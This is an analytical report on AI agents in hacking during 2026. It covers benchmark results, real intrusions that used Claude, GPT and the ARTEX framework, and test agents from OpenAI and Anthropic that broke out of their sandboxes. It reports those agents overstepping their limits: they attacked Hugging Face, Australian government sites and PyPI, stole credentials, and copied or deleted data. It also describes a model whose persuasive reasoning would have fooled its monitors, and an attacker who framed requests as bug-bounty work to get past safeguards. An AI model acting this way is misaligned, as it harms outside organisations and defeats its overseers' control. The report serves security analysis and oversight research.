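A test score depends partly on how long the testers let the agent work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, even by models that now finish most of the time.

AISI studied this effect with Irregular, a company that tests models on hacking tasks, using models released up to November 2025. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on single-skill tasks. For about 8 percent of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, often because they lost track of their work or could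 not recover from a mistake.

An agent can use extra computing for one long attempt, in which it explores, corrects its errors and retries failed stages, or for several fresh attempts that each start from the beginning. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. Much of hacking allows such checks; for example, an agent can test a stolen password by trying to log in.

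Longer tasks also need more tokens. By AISI's rule of thumb, a task a person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task millions, and a week's work billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task raised the estimated time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours.

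These token budgets are inexpensive. An attempt at a single-skill task, with up to 50 million tokens, cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. A 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, but that model didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Irregular proposes cost per success as a better measure: the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeded in three of ten attempts at $85 each, the cost per success would be about $280. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, and it falls as the budget grows. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

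A failed attempt in a laboratory wastes some money on tokens, but a failed attempt on a company may also warn its defenders and spoil the next one. This matters less to a criminal who does not care which company pays and can move on to another. If an agent succeeded once in ten attempts and the criminal used it once on each of 30 equally weak networks they had a way into, it would gain control of three on average. A spy agency that wants the files of one particular ministry cannot switch targets in this way.

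### Attacks from a single instruction

AISI's ranges mainly measure how many steps an agent completes. A test published by the security firm Cato Networks in July 2026 was more about how little direction an agent needs. *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers gave GPT-5.5 one high-level objective in a controlled network that resembled a typical company's. The network used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and machines. From that one prompt, the agent carried out reconnaissance, exploitation, internal discovery, privilege escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. In the fastest case, it gained administrator control of the network in about 40 minutes.

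Before the 40-minute result, the researchers had run six other scenarios, and they drew on what they had learned from them. In those scenarios, the agent changed its approach when a route failed or the conditions changed. In one, it built a new channel for moving data through a machine it already controlled. Cato Networks says that this does not show the model discovering new kinds of attack and that the results may not apply to every company. The test shows that one prompt can be enough, but Palmer's article gives no success rate.

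Guy Waizel, a Cato Networks spokesman, said the danger comes from combining a model with orchestration, information about the target and proven tools. "One prompt" describes only what the human does during the attack, not the work of preparing the scaffold and tools.

Irregular tests the same ability with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long scenarios in which an agent has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, compared with 27 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, which would matter more than the average to an attacker who can keep trying.

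OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which OpenAI's rules require safeguards even for internal use. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

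The second condition comes closest to describing autonomous, multi-stage attacks, but the system card's summary of Astra's abilities matches the first. It describes finding unknown flaws and developing exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The label alone is therefore not evidence that Astra can plan and complete a whole intrusion into a hardened network, and Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that it can. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a browser component, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in Irregular's hardest category, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws.

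### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A failed attempt uses only tokens, so retries help an agent complete a chain of steps as much as they ever could. The builders also deliberately put an attack path into the network, so an agent on The Last Ones always has a route to the end. An intruder in a real company may spend days on a network that has no usable route.

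AISI concludes from the first Mythos Preview results that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. It does not claim to know how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models with PACEbench, which has 32 environments of increasing realism. The simplest contain one machine with one known flaw. Others mix vulnerable machines with harmless ones, so the agent has to work out which are worth attacking. Adding harmless machines sharply lowered some models' scores. MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 0.35 on the single machines to 0.05 on the mixed networks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.59 to 0.37. GPT-5.2 fell only from 0.41 to 0.37. Many agents wasted effort on the harmless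 machines or could not tell them apart from the vulnerable ones.

PACEbench also has chained environments, in which the agent must take over one machine to reach the next. No model finished the longest chain, which links three flaws across two networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but could not use it to get further. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to agents making poor use of what they had found and losing sight of the overall goal. The test's limit of 150 actions per attempt may also have contributed. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded at a 32-step attack, which shows that agents can now complete long chains.

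In the last group of environments, a web application firewall protects the vulnerable machine by automatically blocking suspicious web requests. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but their results table gives three models a score of 0.333, which would mean one success out of three. Either way, the firewalls stopped most of the attacks. A firewall is only a small part of a real defence, which would also include a security team that investigates odd logins and disconnects machines.

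In July 2026, AISI described an exercise in which its engineers had several models look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its own research platform. Using less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data by linking five separate steps. Nobody had planted that path, so the exercise addresses the objection that testers build the route in advance. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the path. The exercise did not test whether anyone would have noticed an attacker using these faults.

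Evasion, or getting past security measures without being caught or blocked, is the skill that would matter most against an alert defender. Irregular tested it separately in its short, single-skill challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks but in only 52 percent of attempts at evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51 percent on evasion, so GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on that skill, even though its results on long scenarios were more than double Sol's.

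In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with three defences: active monitoring, software that watches each machine for suspicious behaviour, and real-time incident response. Its ranges still had none of these in July, and by late October AISI had listed no publication announcing results from a range with active defenders.

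## AI agents in real intrusions during 2026

Attacks on real organisations can fill some of the gaps in the test results, because the networks have real defences and nobody has planted a route through them. But investigators see only what the attackers leave behind. In some of the 2026 cases, they have the attackers' instructions to their agents, which are the best evidence of who made the decisions. In others, they infer the AI's role from little more than file names.

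### The breaches of the Mexican government

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into federal, state and municipal bodies across Mexico. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, recovered a large collection of material from the operation. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit published its first findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. The stolen data included tax and identity records on 195 million people or businesses and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Live Science attributes the intrusions to a small group, while Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) attributes them to one person.

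The attacker used models from two companies. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, helped Gambit with part of the investigation and describes the models' roles in *AI in the Breach*. Claude planned the intrusions, wrote the attack tools and used them. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. To get past Claude's safeguards, the attacker presented the requests as bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report flaws.

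The recovered material includes 1,088 prompts from 34 sessions, 5,317 commands that the AI carried out, more than 400 attack scripts and 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers, according to Xcitium's *Claude AI and Critical Infrastructure*. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* adds that about 75 percent of the remote commands went through Claude Code.

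These figures give a rough idea of how much Claude decided. It carried out about five commands per prompt, so the attacker probably wasn't dictating each one. But we can't tell from an average whether a given prompt spelled out every command or set a goal and left the rest to Claude.

The GPT reports specified "exactly which internal targets to attack next" and which login details to use, according to Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. The operator formally made those decisions, but if the operator nearly always followed the reports' recommendations, the models were doing most of the orchestration. The campaign falls somewhere between AI-assisted and autonomous, depending on how often the operator overruled the models.

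Published victim counts range from nine to twelve. In early March, ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) cited Gambit's figure of at least ten government agencies, including one financial institution. By April, Gambit's figure was at least nine public bodies. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations and a water utility, although Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* attributes a count of nine to Dragos. The reason for the difference is unclear. Excluding the financial institution would reduce the March figure to nine but would not explain Dragos' 11. Dragos may have counted separately some offices that Gambit grouped together.

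### The water utility in Monterrey

One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The attacker got into its office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to gather information about the internal systems. Claude found a server that connects the office network to the computers that run the utility's industrial equipment.

Dragos analysed more than 350 scripts and other files from the intrusion and reported that nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems. Claude nevertheless recognised what the server was for, rated it a valuable target and noticed that its login page required only a password. It studied the manufacturer's documentation and listed default passwords and passwords based on the victim. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a summary for water companies, notes that Claude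 recommended trying these passwords automatically and then did so.

VPN Central's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems* reports that two rounds of password guessing failed and that the attacker then went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the industrial equipment.

Claude singled out the server "unprompted" only in a limited sense. The attacker had asked for a broad survey of the network, which normally includes picking out the most valuable machines, so Claude was working within its task. It added the knowledge that this particular server mattered. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems. It worries that criminals who break into office networks far outnumber those who understand water plants, and that AI could point the larger group towards targets they would otherwise have overlooked.

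Claude also wrote the main tool the attacker used after getting into a network, a program of about 17,000 lines with 49 modules for jobs such as collecting passwords and moving between machines. The program used only publicly known methods. Claude revised it when something failed, which Dragos estimates cut development time from days or weeks to hours. Separately, a basic system for controlling compromised machines became a polished one within two days.

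Dragos declined to call the Monterrey case an autonomous attack. It wrote that it had not yet seen real attackers use autonomous AI to take over or disrupt industrial systems. That is consistent with its account of the case, in which Claude made orchestration decisions by choosing a target and a way to attack it, but got no further than the login page.

### Weaker evidence from elsewhere in Latin America

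Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, investigated two other sets of intrusions in the region. One hit a transport organisation in Mexico, along with federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The other targeted Brazilian financial companies. The two sets shared some relay servers, but Unit 42 tracks them as separate operations.

In the Mexican intrusion in April 2026, the attacker repeatedly tried and failed to copy files containing password data. A series of numbered scripts followed, each apparently correcting the last, until one worked around the problem. Unit 42 also found that a server used in the operation hosted NextChat, an open-source interface for chatting with several language models. It concluded from the failures, the scripts and the interface that the attacker had asked a model to write the workaround.

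The Brazilian attacker tried to install nine versions of one tunnelling program within two hours. Unit 42 found hundreds of scripts on an open server. Some had names that labelled one exploit "creative" and another "careful", which Unit 42 took as a sign that a language model had written the scripts.

Both inferences are plausible, but a programmer working without AI might well write nine numbered versions in an afternoon. The evidence also concerns only who wrote the scripts. Unit 42 states that both groups relied on AI to "orchestrate operations", but the activity it describes fits a person who pastes error messages into a chatbot and runs the code it returns. These cases are best graded as AI-assisted. They show that evidence from the victim's side of an attack reveals little about autonomy, unlike the Monterrey logs, which record the model's own reasoning about a target.

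### What an agentic offensive framework does

The people behind the 2025 espionage campaign had to build a scaffold before they could attack anyone, which Klein thought was the hardest part. By the summer of 2026, attackers could download ready-made scaffolds, called agentic offensive frameworks, that let AI agents run penetration tests or intrusions. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, describes attackers using such frameworks for highly automated intrusions.

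The best known is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry these out with ordinary security tools. The workers record their progress and the machines and weaknesses they find in a shared graph, a set of linked records that every agent can consult.

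The graph connects the steps of an attack by storing what each worker finds. If one worker finds a password in a configuration file and another finds a server that requires a login, the planner can assign a third to try the password on the server. The graph also records a failed login, so the planner can choose another route. Claude's record-keeping served the same purpose in 2025, but ARTEX provides this function to anyone who runs the software.

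ARTEX has no model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning dated 13 November, it can work with Claude and GPT models as well as open or Chinese ones. Cheap DeepSeek models were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers examined, partly because they did not seem to refuse requests framed as penetration testing. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Mexican campaign, as it had in 2025, but it cannot ban attackers who use a downloaded model.

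Other frameworks differ mainly in how people control them. PentAGI has a web page that shows the agents' activity as a diagram of the attack, HexStrike AI connects to existing programs such as Claude Code, and an operator can run Hephaestus entirely from the messaging app Telegram.

Cisco Talos is not fully consistent about how much these tools automate. It reports seeing "full automation of the attack chain", but it also predicts that the frameworks will probably develop autonomous lateral movement and exfiltration, two of the most important stages of an attack. The FBI writes that attackers have already used ARTEX to automate phases from reconnaissance to exfiltration. These statements could all be true if the frameworks can attempt every stage but still often need a person's help with the later ones.

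### Who has used them, and how fast

Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks. The FBI says the first malicious campaigns began by August 2026 at the latest, and Cisco Talos finds that most of the attackers are either financially motivated criminals or groups linked to China. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes an early case in which an attacker stole data from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI estimates that the theft affected about 67,000 people. Another intrusion, through the backup service of the software company ConnectWise, made more than 2,250 of its customers' systems accessible to the attacker.

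The FBI says some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In September, ARTEX users attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), an organisation that reports software flaws. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) relays DIVD's account that the attacker went from initial access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The attack produced more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts, and DIVD attributed it to an agent acting autonomously.

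DIVD also said that the attack used two zero-day flaws, which are flaws the software's makers did not yet know about. If the agent found them itself, the attack would be the clearest exception to the pattern of AI agents repeating known methods. But the attacker could equally have found the flaws beforehand and given them to the agent.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intrusion that Google investigated. The attacker, probably a criminal after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then assembled a group of agents from an AI coding tool and a set of written instructions, without using a ready-made framework. The agents gathered thousands of login details in under six hours, solving technical problems and changing their internet addresses without an operator. But they followed playbooks the attacker had prepared,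 which determined how they scanned for and collected the login details.

In September, Google described the most advanced attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. By 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly using autonomous frameworks with several agents. *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) quotes Google's judgement that hackers' use of AI "has reached a critical inflection point". *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports Google's finding that a framework had turned software flaws into working attacks on its own.

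Google's examples include a campaign against aerospace organisations that used a framework called Cairn. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) places that intrusion in the United States. Palo Alto Networks had published its own findings on Cairn four days before Google's report. According to *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries* (Jones, 2026), the company found that a group with suspected links to China combined Cairn with two Chinese models, DeepSeek and GLM, and attacked at least 19 organisations. The group broke into or took data from ten of them, and exposed more than a million personal records at one. Ten out of 19 is a high success rate, but investigators are more likely to learn of an attack when it succeeds.

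ARTEX's developer, who said the tool was for authorised testing, withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. But the FBI lists copies, modified versions and a commercial edition that remain available, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers or to curious people who never attacked anyone, so the count measures how far the software has spread rather than how many attackers use it. LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026) reported on 1 December that the wave of attacks, which it traces to Asia in September, was still growing.

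### One operator and more than 200 targets

The most informative ARTEX case became public on 29 October, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the American security firm CrowdStrike. Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group it has followed since 2021. The group ran ARTEX from a server that was intermittently open to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it.

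From 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American semiconductor and defence companies. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the initial break-in at nine of them and saw attempts to guess or find passwords at 12 or more others.

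CrowdStrike has also given the press a much higher figure. According to *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), the company found signs of intrusion at about 70 percent of the targets, which would be around 140 organisations, but it had only moderate confidence in some of these cases. Nine is the safer number for intrusions that clearly made progress, though it may be too low if CrowdStrike could not see inside most of the networks.

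The transcripts show the agents linking stages of an attack. In one intrusion, they combined two weaknesses in web software to obtain a cloud account that could send commands to thousands of machines, and from there recovered a company-wide administrator's password. When one route failed, they tried another. At a Greek government body, the operator gave an agent security keys that nobody had replaced since 2022. The agent used them to pose as an administrator and read people's email, then used remote-access settings it found in one person's sent messages to get further in.

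People were also clearly in charge. The transcripts contain messages in Chinese, labelled "human instruction", with orders to install a backdoor on a web server or extract administrators' passwords. In one, the operator asked for Windows machines that did not have CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, which suggests that the operator expected such software to stop the agents or at least detect them. The FBI's list of ARTEX activity supports this, since security software on the machines blocked agents that tried several ways to reach the servers that control a network's accounts.

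Trent reports that the operation issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person at a keyboard. A simple script could produce that speed, as in the 2025 campaign, but the transcripts rule this out because they record the agents changing plans. The intrusions were autonomous by the usual definition, because agents chose most of the steps. They were also closely supervised, and CrowdStrike describes the campaign as one human operator running several operations at once.

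Bot Mutiny points out that no government or victim had confirmed CrowdStrike's account when it appeared. The FBI's later warning is only partial confirmation, because the FBI may have taken several of the entries from CrowdStrike. Those entries closely match the firm's descriptions, even including the search for machines without Falcon. CrowdStrike also sells Falcon, the product the attackers were supposedly avoiding, although it did publish the wording of the instruction.

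### Whether unskilled attackers benefit

A week before the Vapor Panda report, CrowdStrike published a study of four other groups that used agents in attacks. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports that two of the groups had sophisticated scaffolds and two had simple ones. The groups with simple scaffolds still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main obstacle to running such campaigns at scale is token cost, not engineering difficulty. It expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following year.

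The token costs in AISI's tests suggest that this obstacle is small. In a single Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's largest budget for an attempt on its ranges. At the prices AISI paid for its runs, that would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and nearly $1,200 with Claude Opus. These figures are rough because prices depend on the model and on how much text it writes, and they exclude the worker agents. Even so, a spy agency could easily afford either sum, and almost anybody could afford the lower one.

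The two groups' success with simple scaffolds does not show that beginners could have done the same, because an expert may use a simple scaffold when it is good enough. The FBI writes that ARTEX allows people with "minimal technical expertise" to run complex operations, but the campaign with the most detailed record belonged to an experienced espionage group whose operator knew which keys to supply and which machines to avoid.

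Better evidence comes from attackers who clearly lacked some skill. In Monterrey, Claude supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker seemed to lack. The groups that Unit 42 followed apparently used a model to get past technical problems, but they left their own servers open for investigators to find. In both cases AI filled a gap in the attackers' knowledge but did not make them competent overall. A beginner with a framework may get into many weakly protected networks and still be easy to trace.

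### How far the cases confirm autonomy

The table grades the cases with enough detail to judge.

| Intrusions | Evidence of the AI's role | What people did | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | Prompts, commands and scripts | Set tasks, received advice on targets | Between the two |
| Brazilian finance, February 2026 | File names and repeated versions | Probably ran the scripts | AI-assisted |
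| Mexico and Ecuador, from April 2026 | Numbered scripts, a chat interface | Probably ran the scripts | AI-assisted |
| Cloud credential theft, reported September 2026 | Google's investigation | Broke in, wrote the playbooks | Autonomous within a fixed plan |
| DIVD, September 2026 | The victim's own account | Unknown | Autonomous, according to the victim |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Transcripts from the attackers' server | Chose targets, gave instructions at key points | Autonomous, with supervision |

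Nearly all of these cases involved familiar methods, such as exploiting old passwords, unpatched web software and badly configured cloud accounts. Agents added the ability to try these methods in many places at once and use each result immediately. Barriers that would have slowed a human attacker often stopped the agents too. A password withstood attack in Monterrey, and security software blocked lateral movement in some of the ARTEX intrusions. These are only a few incidents, but they provide some of the first evidence, unavailable from the cyber ranges, of how agents perform against working defences.

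The cases confirm that agents can choose and link most of the steps of a real intrusion once a person has given them a target, but they are much weaker evidence that agents can work without further human help. In the Vapor Panda case, the operator stepped in at some of the points where the agents most needed help, and nobody knows how the agents would have performed without those instructions. DIVD's 12-minute intrusion may be an example of an agent that needed no help, but that claim rests on the victim's reading of its own records, and a victim cannot see whether someone was sending the agents instructions.

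The known cases are also a biased sample. CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's transcripts because the group left its server open. Bot Mutiny notes that researchers learned about the South Korean attacker from open folders that contained the history of Claude Code sessions. Attackers who protect their servers leave no such record, and their victims may see only a fast intrusion with ordinary tools. The true number of intrusions by agents is therefore probably higher than the published cases suggest. Least is known about the most careful users of these frameworks, who may need to intervene more or less often than Vapor Panda did.

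## Intrusions by AI agents that no attacker directed

A human operator directed Vapor Panda's agents. In several other intrusions in 2026, agents that AI companies were testing broke into outside organisations without an operator directing them or any employee choosing the targets. The companies hold the test transcripts, so they can trace the agents' decisions.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

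In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. They got from there into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by a route that OpenAI traces in its technical report on the incident.

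From 8 July, the agents escaped onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software packages. Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found the login details of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their own login details, and agents were soon running commands on those servers. They set up a command channel, gained higher privileges, moved into connected systems, and copied private data and four private code repositories. They went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

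One agent running the research model carried out the main line of the attack, but others contributed. The agents shared stolen login details through a message board they improvised on the package server, first by leaving files there and later by writing messages in folder names. The board served much the same purpose as the shared graph in ARTEX.

OpenAI says the agents kept going because they were trying to solve the test. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents had started looking for workarounds in May, when some of their training tasks depended on files they could not reach. One agent left a note on the package server asking others to upload the missing file.

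OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the package server, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline and closed the weaknesses they had identified. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out through a different flaw the next day.

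Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert notified OpenAI that agents were attacking its own research network, in activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to recognise its agents' part in the attack.

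This is stronger evidence of autonomy than any of the criminal or espionage cases, because the agents linked the stages of an attack on a working company without an operator's help. However, the conditions were unusual. The main model was never meant for release, the safeguards were off, and agents in separate runs could build on one another's discoveries.

### Other reports about OpenAI's agents

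One of the later reports that seem to describe further intrusions is probably about Hugging Face again. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion article of 25 August 2026 by Richard Werner of the security firm Trend Micro, describes an intrusion "this month" into an unnamed major AI infrastructure platform. It says that the attack began with a malicious dataset, that the agent had escaped from a company's internal test of hacking ability, and that the victim relied on an open-weight model to analyse the attack after other companies' models refused to help. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) had reported in July that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model running on its own servers. The details match so closely that "this month" is probably a mistake, and there is no good reason to count a second intrusion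 in August.

Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports separate cases that Transluce, a non-profit AI safety organisation, published on 23 September. Transluce attributed attacks on two websites to OpenAI's agents. One of the sites was an Australian government site for healthcare statistics. OpenAI had given the agents an internal evaluation with questions about Australia. When public sources did not contain the answers, the agents looked for private data. The security company Cloudflare blocked two attempts, so the agents switched to a server for testing changes, got past its bot filters and downloaded unpublished statistics. They did not reach any patient data.

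The agents used similar tactics on the other site, Data USA, which displays US government statistics. Transluce also found that agents had scanned the University of New Mexico's digital library for weaknesses after failing to download a file, but it is unclear whether those agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed activity on "several Australian government websites" and said its review was continuing. It is not clear how long the agents went unnoticed.

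Someone had asked these agents to answer questions, not to take a hacking test, and they turned to hacking when ordinary research failed. Adrian Culley of the security firm SafeBreach said the agent had treated a restriction "as an obstacle rather than a boundary". The Australian case is in one respect more worrying than the one at Hugging Face, even though the agents did less damage, because far more people ask agents to look things up than to attack a computer.

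### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and a longer assessment in September that added a fourth incident. All four began as capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and did not specify which systems were off limits, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

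| Model | Steps it linked | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Continued after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found flaws in a company's systems, took login details, entered a database, copied and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the test, because it shared the fictional target's name |
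| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, collected login details from a machine that installed it, entered a security company's database | Called the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application | Thought it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it concluded the target was real |

Mythos 5 took the most steps. It needed an account to publish its package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, and the account required an email address. It tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages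 for malware.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had been misinformed about its surroundings. It revised that view in September. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the evidence came from real systems in only about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and that it was reckless about possible harm.

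Anthropic also reran parts of the transcript with changes. Stronger hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the target might be real, but had little effect on its actions. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the task made it stop 90 percent of the time when the reminder had just arrived, but only 40 percent when the reminder was three turns old. The reruns cover short stretches with partly simulated results, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that an agent on a long task can stop following an instruction it would have obeyed at first.

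The internal model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it seems, because the model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns. The mistaken internet connection does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. Newer models do better but are not reliable. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

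Nobody noticed any of the four intrusions while they were happening. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and found three of them the next day, the earliest dating from April. It began notifying the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not detected anything. Its search missed the fourth intrusion, which took place in January and came to light in August.

### Analysing an intrusion without an adversary

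Threat intelligence analysts normally try to work out who is behind an intrusion and what they want, because this helps predict the next target. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test. But analysts would have seen stolen login details, a hidden command channel and copies of private code, which look like signs of espionage or of preparation for tampering with software that thousands of developers download.

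ATT&CK can still describe the individual actions, as it can in any autonomous attack, but the motive for the whole operation is harder to account for. An organisation usually judges its risk by asking which spies or criminals would want its data. That method would rate a university library as low-risk, and it could not have predicted an attack by agents that needed one particular file.

A transcript helps show what an agent was trying to do, but not conclusively. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that monitoring software that read this reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning was persuasive. Unclear intent also makes the severity of a case harder to score. A hostile government could claim that its agent had run out of control, and a victim without the transcripts would struggle to disprove it.

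The lack of an attacker matters less in the first hours of a response. Hugging Face replaced stolen login details before it knew who had taken them. Afterwards, an operator with no hostile aim can help the victim, which a criminal would not do. OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and shut down the research model. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised the cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

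Someone is still responsible when an intrusion has no hostile aim. Werner argues that a company is accountable for building an autonomous system, testing it with fewer constraints and failing to contain it. On this view, analysts can still attribute an intrusion to the company that ran the agent. But they cannot use the company's aims to predict where the agent will go next, since OpenAI had no interest in Hugging Face's passwords.

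### The US practices for "control incidents"

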